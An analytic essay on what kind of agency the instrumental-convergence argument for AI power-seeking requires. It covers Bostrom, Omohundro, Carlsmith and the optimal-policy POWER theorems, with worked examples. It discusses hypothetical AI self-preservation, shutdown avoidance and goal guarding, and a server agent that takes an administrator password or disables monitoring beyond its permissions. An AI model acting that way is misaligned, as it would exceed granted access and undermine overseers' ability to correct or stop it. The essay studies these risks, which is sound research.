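# What sense of agency do arguments for AI power-seeking require?

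## The power-seeking argument and three meanings of "agent"

A final goal is one a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps achieve something else. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources, serve a very wide range of final goals. Researchers who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) have argued from this thesis that capable AI systems with very different final goals will tend to seek power, possibly at the expense of humans. The argument is about "agents", but its proponents do not all mean the same thing by that word.

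The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual statement in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He held that there are several things whose attainment "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. It is disputed whether agents are likely to pursue these things because they are useful. Stephen Omohundro had proposed much the same idea in 2008 under the name "basic drives". Bostrom thought the name misleading because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, for example, without having a drive to file them.

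A system whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to run, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. It also has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals. If someone alters a paperclip-making system so that making paperclips is no longer its goal, it will probably make fewer of them. Bostrom considered preserving final goals more basic than survival for software, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops. Such a system also has a reason to acquire resources, because matter, energy and computing time are useful for almost any project.

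Bostrom qualified the point about resources by noting that an agent may not find them worth the effort if it has no easy way to get them or has rivals as strong as itself. But he also argued that even the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could lead to unlimited acquisition if the agent were an expected utility maximizer, which always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value on one fixed scale. After making its 32 paperclips, such an agent would keep gathering resources to recheck the count, as long as no other action had a higher expected value. A program that made 32 paperclips and stopped would have done the same job, so the example depends on what kind of agent has the goal.

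Tarsney (2025) observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that many of these instrumental goals are forms of power. Power here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and power-seeking means choosing actions that lead to more power than the alternatives would.

The thesis matters for AI risk because it would let us make predictions about a system without knowing its final goals. Bostrom's example is a superintelligent system that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi. That goal has nothing to do with people, but the system would have a reason to take over physical resources and remove threats to itself, and people are a possible threat. Tarsney notes that the argument needs two more premises to reach catastrophe. The first is that developers cannot be very confident, before they release a system, that they have trained the tendency to seek power out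 of it. The second is that a system with superhuman abilities and an interest in power would endanger humanity. Tarsney defends only part of the argument and is unsure how strong the whole argument is.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) sets out Joe Carlsmith's well-known version of the power-seeking argument in six steps. The first is that it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and "agentic" in the relevant way. The fourth is that some of these systems, having goals their makers did not intend, will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. The first step limits the argument to systems that are agentic in the relevant way, so which systems it covers depends on what "agentic" means.

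### Three senses of agency

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) lists seven earlier characterizations of an agent and adds an eighth. Bostrom ties intelligence to skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which suggests a claim about how a system works internally. Tarsney starts from systems that act on their goals and beliefs. His formal results assume an expected utility maximizer, which he calls an "undeniably" substantive assumption. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses the best possible behavior for a given reward to represent highly intelligent agents. Three senses of agency cover most of what arguments for AI power-seeking rely on.

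**Behavioral coherence** means that a system's choices across situations fit one stable set of preferences over outcomes. An observer can test for it without examining the system's internals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, uses a definition of this general type, which counts only measurable patterns of behavior and leaves out internal states. Expected utility maximization is a demanding form of behavioral coherence because it requires a numerical scale for outcomes and a fixed way of weighing risks.

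**Internal optimization** means that the system itself represents outcomes and searches for actions that produce the ones it favors. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. They say that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal algorithm and cannot be determined from its inputs and outputs alone. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) sets a weaker requirement, that an agent be able to represent how actions relate to outcomes. Internal optimization also requires a search that uses this representation.

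**Having a training objective** means that training increased some quantity. This is a fact about the system's history and leaves open what the system now does and how.

Hubinger and colleagues name the objective that belongs to each sense. The *behavioral objective* is the one an ideal observer would infer from the system's behavior, the *mesa-objective* is the one a learned search process uses, and the *base objective* is the one the training process used to select the system. They use separate names because the three can differ, and a system can have one without the others.

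A network that sorts photographs has a training objective, low error, but it generally does not search for ways to reduce error while it sorts. A hand-written route planner does search, since it compares possible routes and returns the shortest, but it has no training objective because nobody trained it. Suppose a programmer runs the planner on every pair of towns in a country and stores the answers in a table. The table gives the same routes as the planner, so its choices are just as coherent, but it does not search.

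If coherence is defined loosely enough, everything is coherent. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a bottle cap perfectly optimizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. The restriction to preferences over outcomes is meant to exclude such cases, but it does so only if the list of outcomes isn't chosen to fit whatever the system happens to do.

Even when a system has both a training objective and a goal, the two may differ. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. During training, reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent may competently navigate to the red objects. A trained system's learned goal is what it in fact pursues, if anything, so the maze agent's learned goal would then be to reach red objects.

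In practice, it can be hard to tell which sense of "agent" applies to a current language model. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B move through small grid mazes to a goal square. In mazes that held a key but no door for it to open, the model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs. It also picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. We cannot tell from the moves alone whether the model had adopted the key as a minor goal or had misjudged what the maze required. Arghal and colleagues therefore also examined the model's internal activity, from which they decoded a rough map of the grid and plans several moves long. This is evidence for some parts of internal optimization, but it does not establish that the model compared these plans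 with others.

A separate question is whether capable systems that are agents in one sense tend to be agents in the others. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but add in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if it learned that its actions had different effects. A thermostat alone is not an agent by this definition, because it would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, but the thermostat together with its designers is. For the same reason, they count the process of training by reward as an agent, but generally not a finished system whose behavior no longer changes. So a training objective may be a sign of agency in the training process, with little of it left in the finished system.

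### An agent that manages servers

Suppose a company uses a software agent built on a language model to keep its web service running. The agent's account lets it read logs and restart programs, which is all it needs for the task. But the agent can also read a file containing an administrator's password, which would let it create accounts, change backups and switch off monitoring.

To be behaviorally coherent, this server agent would have to make choices that fit one ranking of outcomes, such as less downtime before more, whether during outages, on quiet nights or under new managers. It would not be coherent if it accepted an hour of downtime to save money on Monday but refused the same trade on Tuesday, with nothing relevant changed. Internal optimization would require the agent to predict the results of several repairs and choose one based on those predictions. An agent that merely produced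 the commands engineers usually type after a given error message would not qualify, even if an optimizing agent would produce the same commands. The agent has a training objective as long as its developers trained it to raise some score, such as the share of simulated faults it repaired.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes the instruction given at deployment, here the company's "keep the service running", from the criterion used in training and from the objective that best describes behavior. The server agent might have all three, each with different content.

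In this setting, the agent would be seeking power if it used the administrator's password when it could have made the repair without it. Having wide permissions does not count. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, from Tom's Hardware, describes an agent that reportedly wiped a finished season from a production server it had been given access to. Broad access led to serious harm, but the headline facts give no sign that the agent had sought that access. Not every use of the password would support the argument from instrumental convergence, either. The agent might use it out of a habit picked up from human engineers, who often work from administrator accounts. According to the argument, the agent will take the wider rights because they help with its goal, and would do so under many different goals.

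### States, rewards and optimal policies

The formal versions of the argument use a simple model of decision-making called a Markov decision process. A *state* is a situation the system can be in, and an *action* is a move it can make there. What happens next depends only on the present state and the action, perhaps with some chance involved. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state. The server agent's situation, cut down to three states, might look like this:

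| State | Actions available | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted: the agent has only the rights its task needs | stay; take administrator rights | 1 |
| Administrator: wide rights, service unchanged | stay; hand the rights back; rebuild the service | 0 |
| Rebuilt: faster service, the agent's session closed | stay | 3 |

A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the system does in each state. With two choices in the first state, three in the second and one in the third, there are six policies that involve no randomness. Comparing them requires a *discount rate* γ, a number at least 0 and less than 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power k. When γ is near 0, only the immediate future matters, and as γ approaches 1, the distant future comes to matter almost as much as the present.

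From the restricted state, a policy of staying there earns 1 at every step, for a total of 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). A policy of taking the administrator rights and then rebuilding earns 1, then 0, then 3 at every later step, for a total of 1 + 3γ²/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, staying earns 10 and rebuilding earns 25.3. With γ = 0.2, staying earns 1.25 and rebuilding earns 1.15. The two totals are equal at γ = 1/3. An *optimal policy* is one whose total no other policy exceeds on the given reward function, so in this example the optimal policy takes the rights whenever γ is above 1/3.

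Taking the rights is also power-seeking in the sense defined above, because the agent can reach all three states within one step from the administrator state but only two from the restricted state. The agent then gives up this power with the rebuild, since the closed session leaves it only one option. But if the restricted state earned 1 and the others nothing, the optimal policy would be to stay in the restricted state at every discount rate above 0. One reward function therefore proves little about a general tendency, and the theorem of Turner and colleagues concerns what is optimal for most reward functions.

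The model defines the best policy but does not explain how a system comes to have any policy. *Reinforcement learning* is one way for a system to acquire a policy, by trial and error. The system acts, receives rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts its policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Nobody tells the system which action was correct, and the reward may come long after the action that led to it. For the server agent, the developers might run thousands of simulated faults, score each attempt at repair, and after each batch adjust the numerical weights of the neural network that produces the agent's commands. Sutton and Barto's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, bases the field on the hypothesis that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of such a reward. This may be right as a way for designers to express a goal.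 It does not follow that the trained network represents the reward or aims at it, and Hubinger and colleagues stress that once training ends, the system's output no longer depends on the objective used to train it. Training also produces whatever policy the algorithm had reached when it stopped, which may not be optimal.

Suppose the company knows only that its server agent has a training objective. It cannot justifiably infer that the agent will tend to take the administrator's password unless something connects the objective to the agent's choices. That connection might come from coherent behavior, internal search, or some property of the training process that requires neither. A sense of agency is necessary for a version of the power-seeking argument if that version fails for systems that lack agency in that sense. It is sufficient if, together with the version's other stated premises,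 it establishes the conclusion. For each version, which sense of agency is necessary, which is sufficient, and what else must be added?

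## What the informal arguments assume about agents

Thorstad separates Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence into two claims. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things, such as survival and resources, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Thorstad quotes three later definitions of instrumental convergence that contain only Goal Realization. The power-seeking argument requires Goal Pursuit because its conclusion is a prediction about what AI systems will do.

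### From usefulness to pursuit

Goal Realization is a claim about goals and environments. In the server example, the administrator's password would help someone who wanted to speed up the web service, delete the backups, or mine cryptocurrency on the company's machines. This is true even if no human or machine wants to do any of these things. A security auditor could establish it by listing what the account can do.

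The claim assumes a hypothetical user with certain abilities. Levinstein and Rushing (2023) point out in *Robustness and Resource Control* that a car is much more useful for getting to work on time if you know how to drive. The claim also has exceptions for particular goods. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain because it has little further use for it.

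Goal Pursuit requires something that connects the usefulness of power to a system's choices. For a single system, the argument might go like this:

1. Power would help achieve any of a wide range of goals in the situations the system will face.
2. The system has a final goal in that range.
3. The system can recognize that power would help with this goal.
4. The system chooses actions because they help with its goal.
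5. Nothing else about the system or its situation outweighs or blocks this reason to seek power.
6. Therefore, the system will seek power.

If this holds for many systems with different goals, Goal Pursuit is true.

The premise that the system has a final goal already assumes agency. A training objective does not establish that premise, because the system may have learned a different goal or none. One of the premises about recognizing and choosing can also be false while the other is true. The server agent might be able to explain exactly what administrator rights allow, yet issue its repair commands out of habit. Or it might plan its repairs carefully using a model of the server that leaves out the password file.

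Behavioral coherence could replace both premises. If the server agent's choices fit one ranking of outcomes in every situation, and using the password leads to the outcome it ranks highest, then it uses the password, however it arrives at its choices. But its choices must still fit that ranking when the password is available, and an observer who has seen only ordinary repairs does not know whether they do.

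The fifth premise concerns what an agent values, not whether it is an agent. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. He uses the example to show that Goal Pursuit is harder to establish than Goal Realization, and argues that a catastrophe would require a still stronger claim about how far agents will go. The example also shows that agency is not sufficient for power-seeking. A person who can plan, knows what money is for, and may be perfectly coherent can still refuse to rob banks because of what else they value.

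### Whether coherence is a premise or a result

Omohundro's version of the argument applies to the widest class of systems. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, he argues that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system will converge on a particular architecture through learning and self-improvement. He defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, regardless of whether its designers used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

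Omohundro's argument starts from self-modification. A system has a strong reason to improve its own algorithms, because it will perform better from then on. But a change that subtly altered its goals could make it act against its present goals for the rest of its existence, so it has a reason to study itself first and to make its goals explicit. It also has a reason to remove irrationalities from its choices, if that doesn't take too many resources, because an incoherent agent can lose resources for nothing in return. In Omohundro's view, the limit of this process is an agent that maximizes expected utility. Such an agent will protect itself, guard its utility function (the scale on which it values outcomes) and acquire resources.

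Behavioral coherence is thus a conclusion of Omohundro's argument. The system's goals may at first be implicit in a complicated algorithm, but the system must be able to predict the results of its actions and reason from those predictions, or it could not recognize that improving itself is worthwhile. It must also be able to change its own software or hardware. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro describes rational systems as "a kind of attracting surface" for self-improving systems. This description gives no reason to expect coherence in a system that cannot modify itself.

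Bostrom concludes that agents have no strong general reason to become fully coherent. He accepts that a clever bookmaker can take money from an agent whose probabilities are inconsistent. But he argues that an agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker, or that has a policy of refusing bets, loses little by its inconsistency and may save effort by not removing it.

Bostrom relies on instrumental reasoning. He holds that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize its true instrumental reasons, so he focuses on a hypothetical superintelligence that reasons far better than any human. Since he defines intelligence by this kind of skill, it is hard to deny that such an agent would notice that power is useful. The argument is weaker for systems with uneven abilities, and Bostrom allows that even a superintelligent agent might lack full instrumental rationality in some domains. He also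 suggests that for an agent to have motivations, they may need to play a role in how it makes decisions. This is a loose condition on the agent's internal workings, since he leaves open that a capable system might have nothing that clearly corresponds to beliefs and desires.

Omohundro's main example is a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible. If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so it will try to prevent this. It will also break into computers to get more processing power. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goals have meaning only relative to the search space its designers defined, which contains only chess moves. On this view, replying that the program might have a larger search space would beg the question.

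The objection works against anyone who infers that a program will resist being unplugged because its purpose is to play chess. It is weaker against Omohundro's robot, which is assumed to be able to act in the world and predict the results. The server agent is closer to the robot than to the chess program, because it can already read a file unrelated to its repairs. Whether a robot has reason to resist also depends on its exact goal, since a robot whose only goal was to win its current game would lose nothing by being unplugged afterwards.

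*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) extends the drives to any system that is trying to accomplish something, including committees, insect hives and bacteria. Omohundro excludes only "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off. In his one sentence, he says that if your goal is to play good chess, and improving your algorithms would help, then you *should* try to improve them. This is close to Goal Realization, since it concerns what would serve a goal. But a bacterium cannot work out what it should do. If it tends to do what helps it survive, that is because natural selection favored bacteria that did. Extending the drives to systems like this requires another explanation of why they would act on the drives.

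### How much planning, and of what kind

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out his conditions in more detail. His argument covers systems with three properties:

- *Advanced capabilities*: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning*: the system uses models of the world to form plans that serve its objectives, and it carries those plans out.
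- *Strategic awareness*: those models represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power.

A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a human what would happen if people tried to turn it off, and it would use the same model of the world when planning.

Carlsmith's condition resembles internal optimization but is weaker. He notes that people dispute whether even humans "actually" choose actions by modeling their consequences. He requires only that humans do something close enough to this for us to predict their behavior on that basis, and he applies the same standard to AI. He does not require a particular algorithm or form of representation, expected utility maximization, or an explicit objective function, which Hubinger and colleagues do require. A system also does not have to plan in all circumstances or have the same objectives in all of them.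 It could therefore meet his condition without being behaviorally coherent overall, as long as we can tell what it is aiming at while it plans.

By this standard, AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is an agentic planner, and thermostats and forest fires are not. But AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness, since its model covers only the Go board. Carlsmith is unsure about AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft using complex strategies over long periods, because it may not represent the long-term consequences of what it does. A language model that writes an excellent business plan qualifies as an agentic planner only if it is planning in order to choose its own outputs.

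It is unclear whether "close enough" is a claim about a system's internals. The table of stored routes gives the same answers as the planner that produced it, so for the pairs of towns it covers, we can predict its answers by assuming that it searches. But if a road closes, only the planner will find a detour. The power-seeking argument is often about such cases, in which a system has an opportunity that nobody has tested it on. We need some reason to expect it to respond as a planner would, and the most obvious reason is that it plans. So although Carlsmith's condition is formally about prediction, in practice the evidence for it may have to come from the system's internals.

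A system can meet all of Carlsmith's conditions without seeking power, and he describes instrumental convergence as an empirical claim. He imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and plans to supply only one of the two towns it should serve. It understands what it could do with more power but never considers plans to get it. Training might produce such a system, because developers will penalize any power-seeking they observe. Carlsmith finds this possible but "a delicate dance", since the system would have to skip such plans consistently, even where they would serve its objectives. So internal optimization is not sufficient either, unless the system's search includes plans for gaining power.

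In a footnote, Carlsmith sketches a version of the argument that does not mention plans or objectives. It starts with a system whose behavior promotes a certain type of outcome in a wide range of complex circumstances. If we should expect this behavior to extend to a new circumstance where seeking power would promote the same type of outcome, then we should expect the system to seek power there. This version requires only a pattern of behavior, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption that the pattern will extend. Carlsmith thinks this assumption is less plausible if training rewarded the outcome while discouraging observable power-seeking. He considers the overall argument strongest when it relies on something like planning.

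Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated environment with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded hiders only for staying out of sight and seekers only for seeing them. But both teams learned to control the objects, and the hiders locked away ramps that the seekers could have used. Carlsmith says it is unclear how much planning this involved. The objects affected the agents' rewards throughout training, so the agents could have learned to grab blocks by trial and error, without ever predicting why it would help. The server agent might likewise pick up a habit of using administrator accounts by trial and error. Such a habit would give less reason than planning would to expect the agent to seek forms of power it never encountered in training.

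The AI researcher Richard Ngo instead treats agency as a cluster of six traits, each of which comes in degrees:

- *Self-awareness*: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behavior affects it.
- *Planning*: it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones.
- *Consequentialism*: it chooses among them by the value of their outcomes.
- *Scale*: its choices are sensitive to effects that are distant in space or time.
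- *Coherence*: it is internally unified behind the plan it judges best.
- *Flexibility*: it adapts its plans as circumstances change.

Planning and consequentialism together come close to internal optimization. Ngo's "coherence" concerns whether the parts of a system work together, whereas behavioral coherence concerns whether an observer can fit the system's choices to one ranking.

Levinstein and Rushing adopt the same list and conclude that only AI systems we can properly think of as planning are candidates for power-seeking. They distinguish having goals from maximizing a utility function, since an observer can describe almost any behavior as maximizing *some* utility function. They focus on planning because a planner pursuing a distant goal benefits from being able to cope with surprises. For example, if a bus to the airport breaks down, a passenger with money for a taxi is better placed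 than one without.

They therefore expect an AI system with goals to seek this kind of robustness, but are much less sure that it would try to control resources that people need. A mathematician who wants to prove theorems would cross the street for $10 million, but she might not spend years getting rich. Levinstein and Rushing give a 25% probability that an advanced AI system would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

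*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses a narrower condition than the six traits. Under its definition, a system plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently chooses what to do by predicting which behavior will bring about the outcomes it favors. The paper's example is PlaNet, an agent that generates many sequences of actions, predicts the result of each with one learned model, and estimates the reward with another. The paper adds that a single neural network without these separate models might do the same implicitly.

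The table compares these conditions with the three senses of agency.

| Source | Behavioral coherence | Internal optimization | Training objective | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro | Expected as a result of self-improvement | Some ability to predict effects and reason about them | Not required | Ability to modify itself |
| Bostrom | A final goal, but not full coherence | Skill at means-ends reasoning, with no fixed mechanism | Not required | Recognizes instrumental reasons; goal extends into the future |
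| Carlsmith | Only while planning; objectives may vary | Planning from a model, or something close enough for prediction | Not required | Strategic awareness; advanced capabilities |
| Levinstein and Rushing, following Ngo | Fairly consistent desires | Planning and consequentialism | Not required | Self-awareness, scale, flexibility |
| Ngo and colleagues | Consistent selection of behavior | Selection by predicted outcomes | Explains where goals come from, but is not part of the definition | Goals of broad scope; awareness of its own situation |

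A training objective is not enough for agency in any of the informal arguments. They all include some condition on how the system predicts or reasons, though Carlsmith would accept a close substitute. Full behavioral coherence appears only in Omohundro's account, as the end point of self-improvement.

### Horizon, awareness and opportunity

Several of the conditions in the last column are independent of all three senses. For example, the system's goal must reach far enough into the future. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* discusses an argument that very intelligent systems will make long-term plans and will work against us if their goals are even slightly wrong, and treats this as a concern specifically about long-term goals. Carlsmith likewise thinks that systems with short-term objectives have weaker incentives to deceive people or gather resources, because they have less time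 to benefit. He adds that a very capable system could do a lot of harm in a short time.

The three-state server example shows that horizon and agency are separate. With the same rewards, the optimal policy takes the administrator rights at a high discount rate but not at a low one. The two policies are equally coherent and differ only in how much they weigh the future.

Another such condition is what Ngo and colleagues call *situational awareness*, the ability to apply knowledge about oneself and one's circumstances when choosing actions. This includes knowing how human supervisors will respond and that one is a machine learning system running on physical hardware. AlphaGo, for example, searches expertly for plans but lacks this knowledge.

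Whether an agent seeks power also depends on how easily it can get it. Carlsmith observes that most people do not try to start a billion-dollar company, because the effort is too great for the likely return, but would walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. Their goals are the same in both cases. If a system has shown no interest in power, the reason may be that power was hard to get, so we should be careful about predicting what it would do if power became easy to get.

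### Defining agency backward from the risk

Carlsmith says he chose his definition of agentic planning to pick out the kind of cognition that would make arguments about the usefulness of power relevant to a system's behavior. He works backward, starting from the systems that the risk argument describes as dangerous and defining agency as what they have in common. One could instead first work out what it is to have goals, using familiar cases such as people, animals and thermostats, and then ask whether systems with goals tend to seek power.

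The backward method can make the argument trivial. If "agentic" means "disposed to seek power when power is useful", then agentic systems seek power by definition, and the only real question left is whether anyone will build one. Carlsmith acknowledges that he has tried to build the validity of such predictions into his definitions, and he warns that people may use a weak concept of agency at one point in their reasoning and a strong one at another. For example, someone might call the server agent "agentic" because it completes long repairs unaided, and then conclude that, because it is agentic, it will seek the administrator's password.

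A second, practical objection is that developers who want to prevent a dangerous kind of goal-directedness need to know how it arises in training. To learn this, they need a description of it that they can apply before any harm occurs. On this view, researchers should first find the core idea of goal-directedness and then adapt it to AI risk.

Defenders of the backward method reply that there may be no exact core to find. We use concepts like "table" and "democracy" without formal definitions, by choosing the features that matter for the purpose at hand. They add that the forward method is less independent of the risk argument than it seems. Intuitions about human goals may miss what is important in machines, and intuitions about superintelligent machines largely come from thinking about the risk. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives this reply some support by arguing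 that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. If that is right, no forward analysis will settle which systems are agents, but it will also be harder to check whether a system meets the backward definition.

The backward method is defensible as long as we can check its conditions without first finding out whether the system seeks power. To test whether the server agent chooses repairs by predicting their effects, we can, for instance, change what a command does, tell the agent, and see whether its choices change. We can test most of Ngo's traits in similar ways on harmless tasks. Carlsmith's "close enough" standard is harder to apply, because the predictions a system must bear out include predictions about power.

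## What the theorem about optimal policies proves

Carlsmith's conditions concern how a system chooses its actions, while Turner and colleagues ask which actions are best. They fix an environment's states, actions and transitions, then consider the different reward functions an agent in it might have. They prove that in many environments, for most of these reward functions, the best policy keeps options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. The result depends on the layout of the environment and on a special definition of "most".

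### Measuring how much an agent can achieve

A policy's *visit distribution* lists how often the agent will visit each state, counting a visit k steps ahead as γ to the power k. In the server example with γ = 0.9, an agent that stays in the restricted state makes 10 discounted visits to it and none to the other states. An agent that takes the administrator rights and then rebuilds the service makes 1 visit to the restricted state, 0.9 to the administrator state and 8.1 to the rebuilt state. To get a policy's total reward, we multiply each entry by that state's reward and add the results. With rewards of 1, 0 and 3, this gives the same totals as before, 10 and 25.3.

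A state from which the agent can do more has a larger set of possible visit distributions. The *optimal value* of a state s, written V\*(s, γ), is the highest total that any policy can earn from it under a given reward function R. If we average this value over many reward functions, we get a measure of how well an agent starting in s could do at a range of goals. Turner and colleagues make two adjustments. They subtract the reward for s itself, because the agent has no control over already being there, and they rescale the result so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1:

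POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The paper's main example has eight states. From the starting state, the agent can shut down permanently, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right, and it can never go back. Each room has an entrance and two inner states, and the agent can move between the inner states. In the right room, it can also stay in either inner state. In the left room, it can stay in the lower state but must leave the upper one after a single step.

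Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. After shutdown, the agent receives the same reward forever. That reward is 1/2 on average, so the shutdown state has a POWER of 0.50.

From the lower state of the right room, the agent can go to whichever inner state has the higher reward and stay there. The higher of these two random rewards is 2/3 on average, so the lower state's POWER is about 0.67.

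From the lower state of the left room, the agent can get the larger of the two rewards at odd-numbered steps. At even-numbered steps it gets only the lower state's reward, because it cannot stay in the upper state even if the reward there is larger. Weighting these steps by the discount rate gives a POWER of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). With γ = 0.9, this is 1.117/1.9, or about 0.59.

Earlier researchers measured an agent's control by its *empowerment*, which in a simple deterministic world depends on how many states the agent can reach in a fixed number of steps. Turner and colleagues object that the number of steps is arbitrary. They also show that two states can have equal empowerment even though only one lets the agent choose an early reward and a later one independently.

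POWER has an arbitrary element too, because it depends on the distribution of rewards. If the only possible reward function gave a reward of 1 for being shut down and 0 for everything else, the shutdown state would have the highest POWER. Tarsney uses a more abstract framework from decision theory and similarly concludes that we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without information about its final goals.

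POWER also measures what an ideal agent could achieve. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery. They describe an environment with an easy branch that leads to two outcomes and a hard branch that leads to three. Two of the outcomes on the hard branch each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. The hard branch tends to have more POWER, but an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find those two actions, so it has more outcomes to choose from on the easy branch. The paper therefore defines a second version of POWER based on the policies an agent can find, but its main theorems use the ideal version.

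One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. By this measure, a patient agent gains very little from acquiring something it could easily acquire later. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. In the server example, the agent can move between the restricted and administrator states this way by taking the administrator rights or handing them back. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, having the rights adds at most 0.01 to the agent's POWER.

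### What "most reward functions" means

To avoid relying on one distribution of rewards, Turner and colleagues take a reward function and reshuffle which states get which rewards. All the versions they can produce in this way make up its *orbit*. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a sequel that drops the assumption of optimality, illustrate the idea with the video game Pac-Man. The player can die at once by running into a ghost, or stay alive and end up eating either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders:

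| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Death is best in two of the six cases, and each of the two fruits is best in another two. Staying alive is best in four cases only because it leads to two of the three outcomes.

For the general case, Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favor one action over another if, in every orbit, the first action is better under at least as many reward functions as the second is. Reward functions under which neither action is better count for neither. This is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "most", because a tie is enough. In the eight-state environment, for example, a reward function that gives a reward of 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere has an orbit of eight members, one for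 each state that could have the reward. Going left is better under three of them, going right is better under another three, and neither is better under the remaining two.

These majorities also cannot be combined into a ranking. Most reward functions may give the right room more POWER than the left, and most may give the left room more POWER than shutdown. It doesn't follow that all three fall in that order for most reward functions, because the two majorities may consist of different reward functions.

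### Why the action with more options cannot lose

To prove that going right gets at least as many votes as going left, Turner and colleagues look for a copy of the left room inside the right room. If we swap each state on the left with its counterpart on the right, everything the agent could do on the left becomes something it can do on the right. The agent also has an extra option on the right, staying in the upper state.

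If going left is better under any given reward function, applying the same swap to its rewards makes going right better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so every reward function that makes going left better has a separate counterpart that makes going right better.

Proposition 6.9 generalizes this argument. Suppose the visit distributions available after one action include a copy of those available after another, and the agent can reach the states involved only by taking one of these two actions. Then, at any discount rate, the action with more options is optimal for at least as many reward functions in every orbit. That action also tends to seek more POWER if the agent cannot return to its current state after taking the action with fewer options.

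The proposition does not establish how large the majority is. In the eight-state environment with uniformly random rewards, we can calculate it for an agent so patient that only its long-run average reward matters. Going right is best for about 47% of reward functions, going left for about 29%, and shutting down immediately for about 24%, even though the environment was chosen to illustrate the tendency to avoid shutdown.

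### Shutdown and the long run

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments contain the exact copies that Proposition 6.9 requires. Their main result, Theorem 6.13, has a weaker requirement, but it holds only for policies that maximize average reward over the long run, which is the limit as γ approaches 1. This average depends on the share of its time that an agent eventually spends in each state, whether it stays in one or cycles through several. The states it passes through before then make no difference.

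The theorem compares two sets of these long-run patterns. Suppose one set contains a copy of the other, and neither set shares any states with the remaining patterns that could be best for some reward function. Then, in every orbit, average-optimal policies end up in the larger set for at least as many reward functions as in the smaller set.

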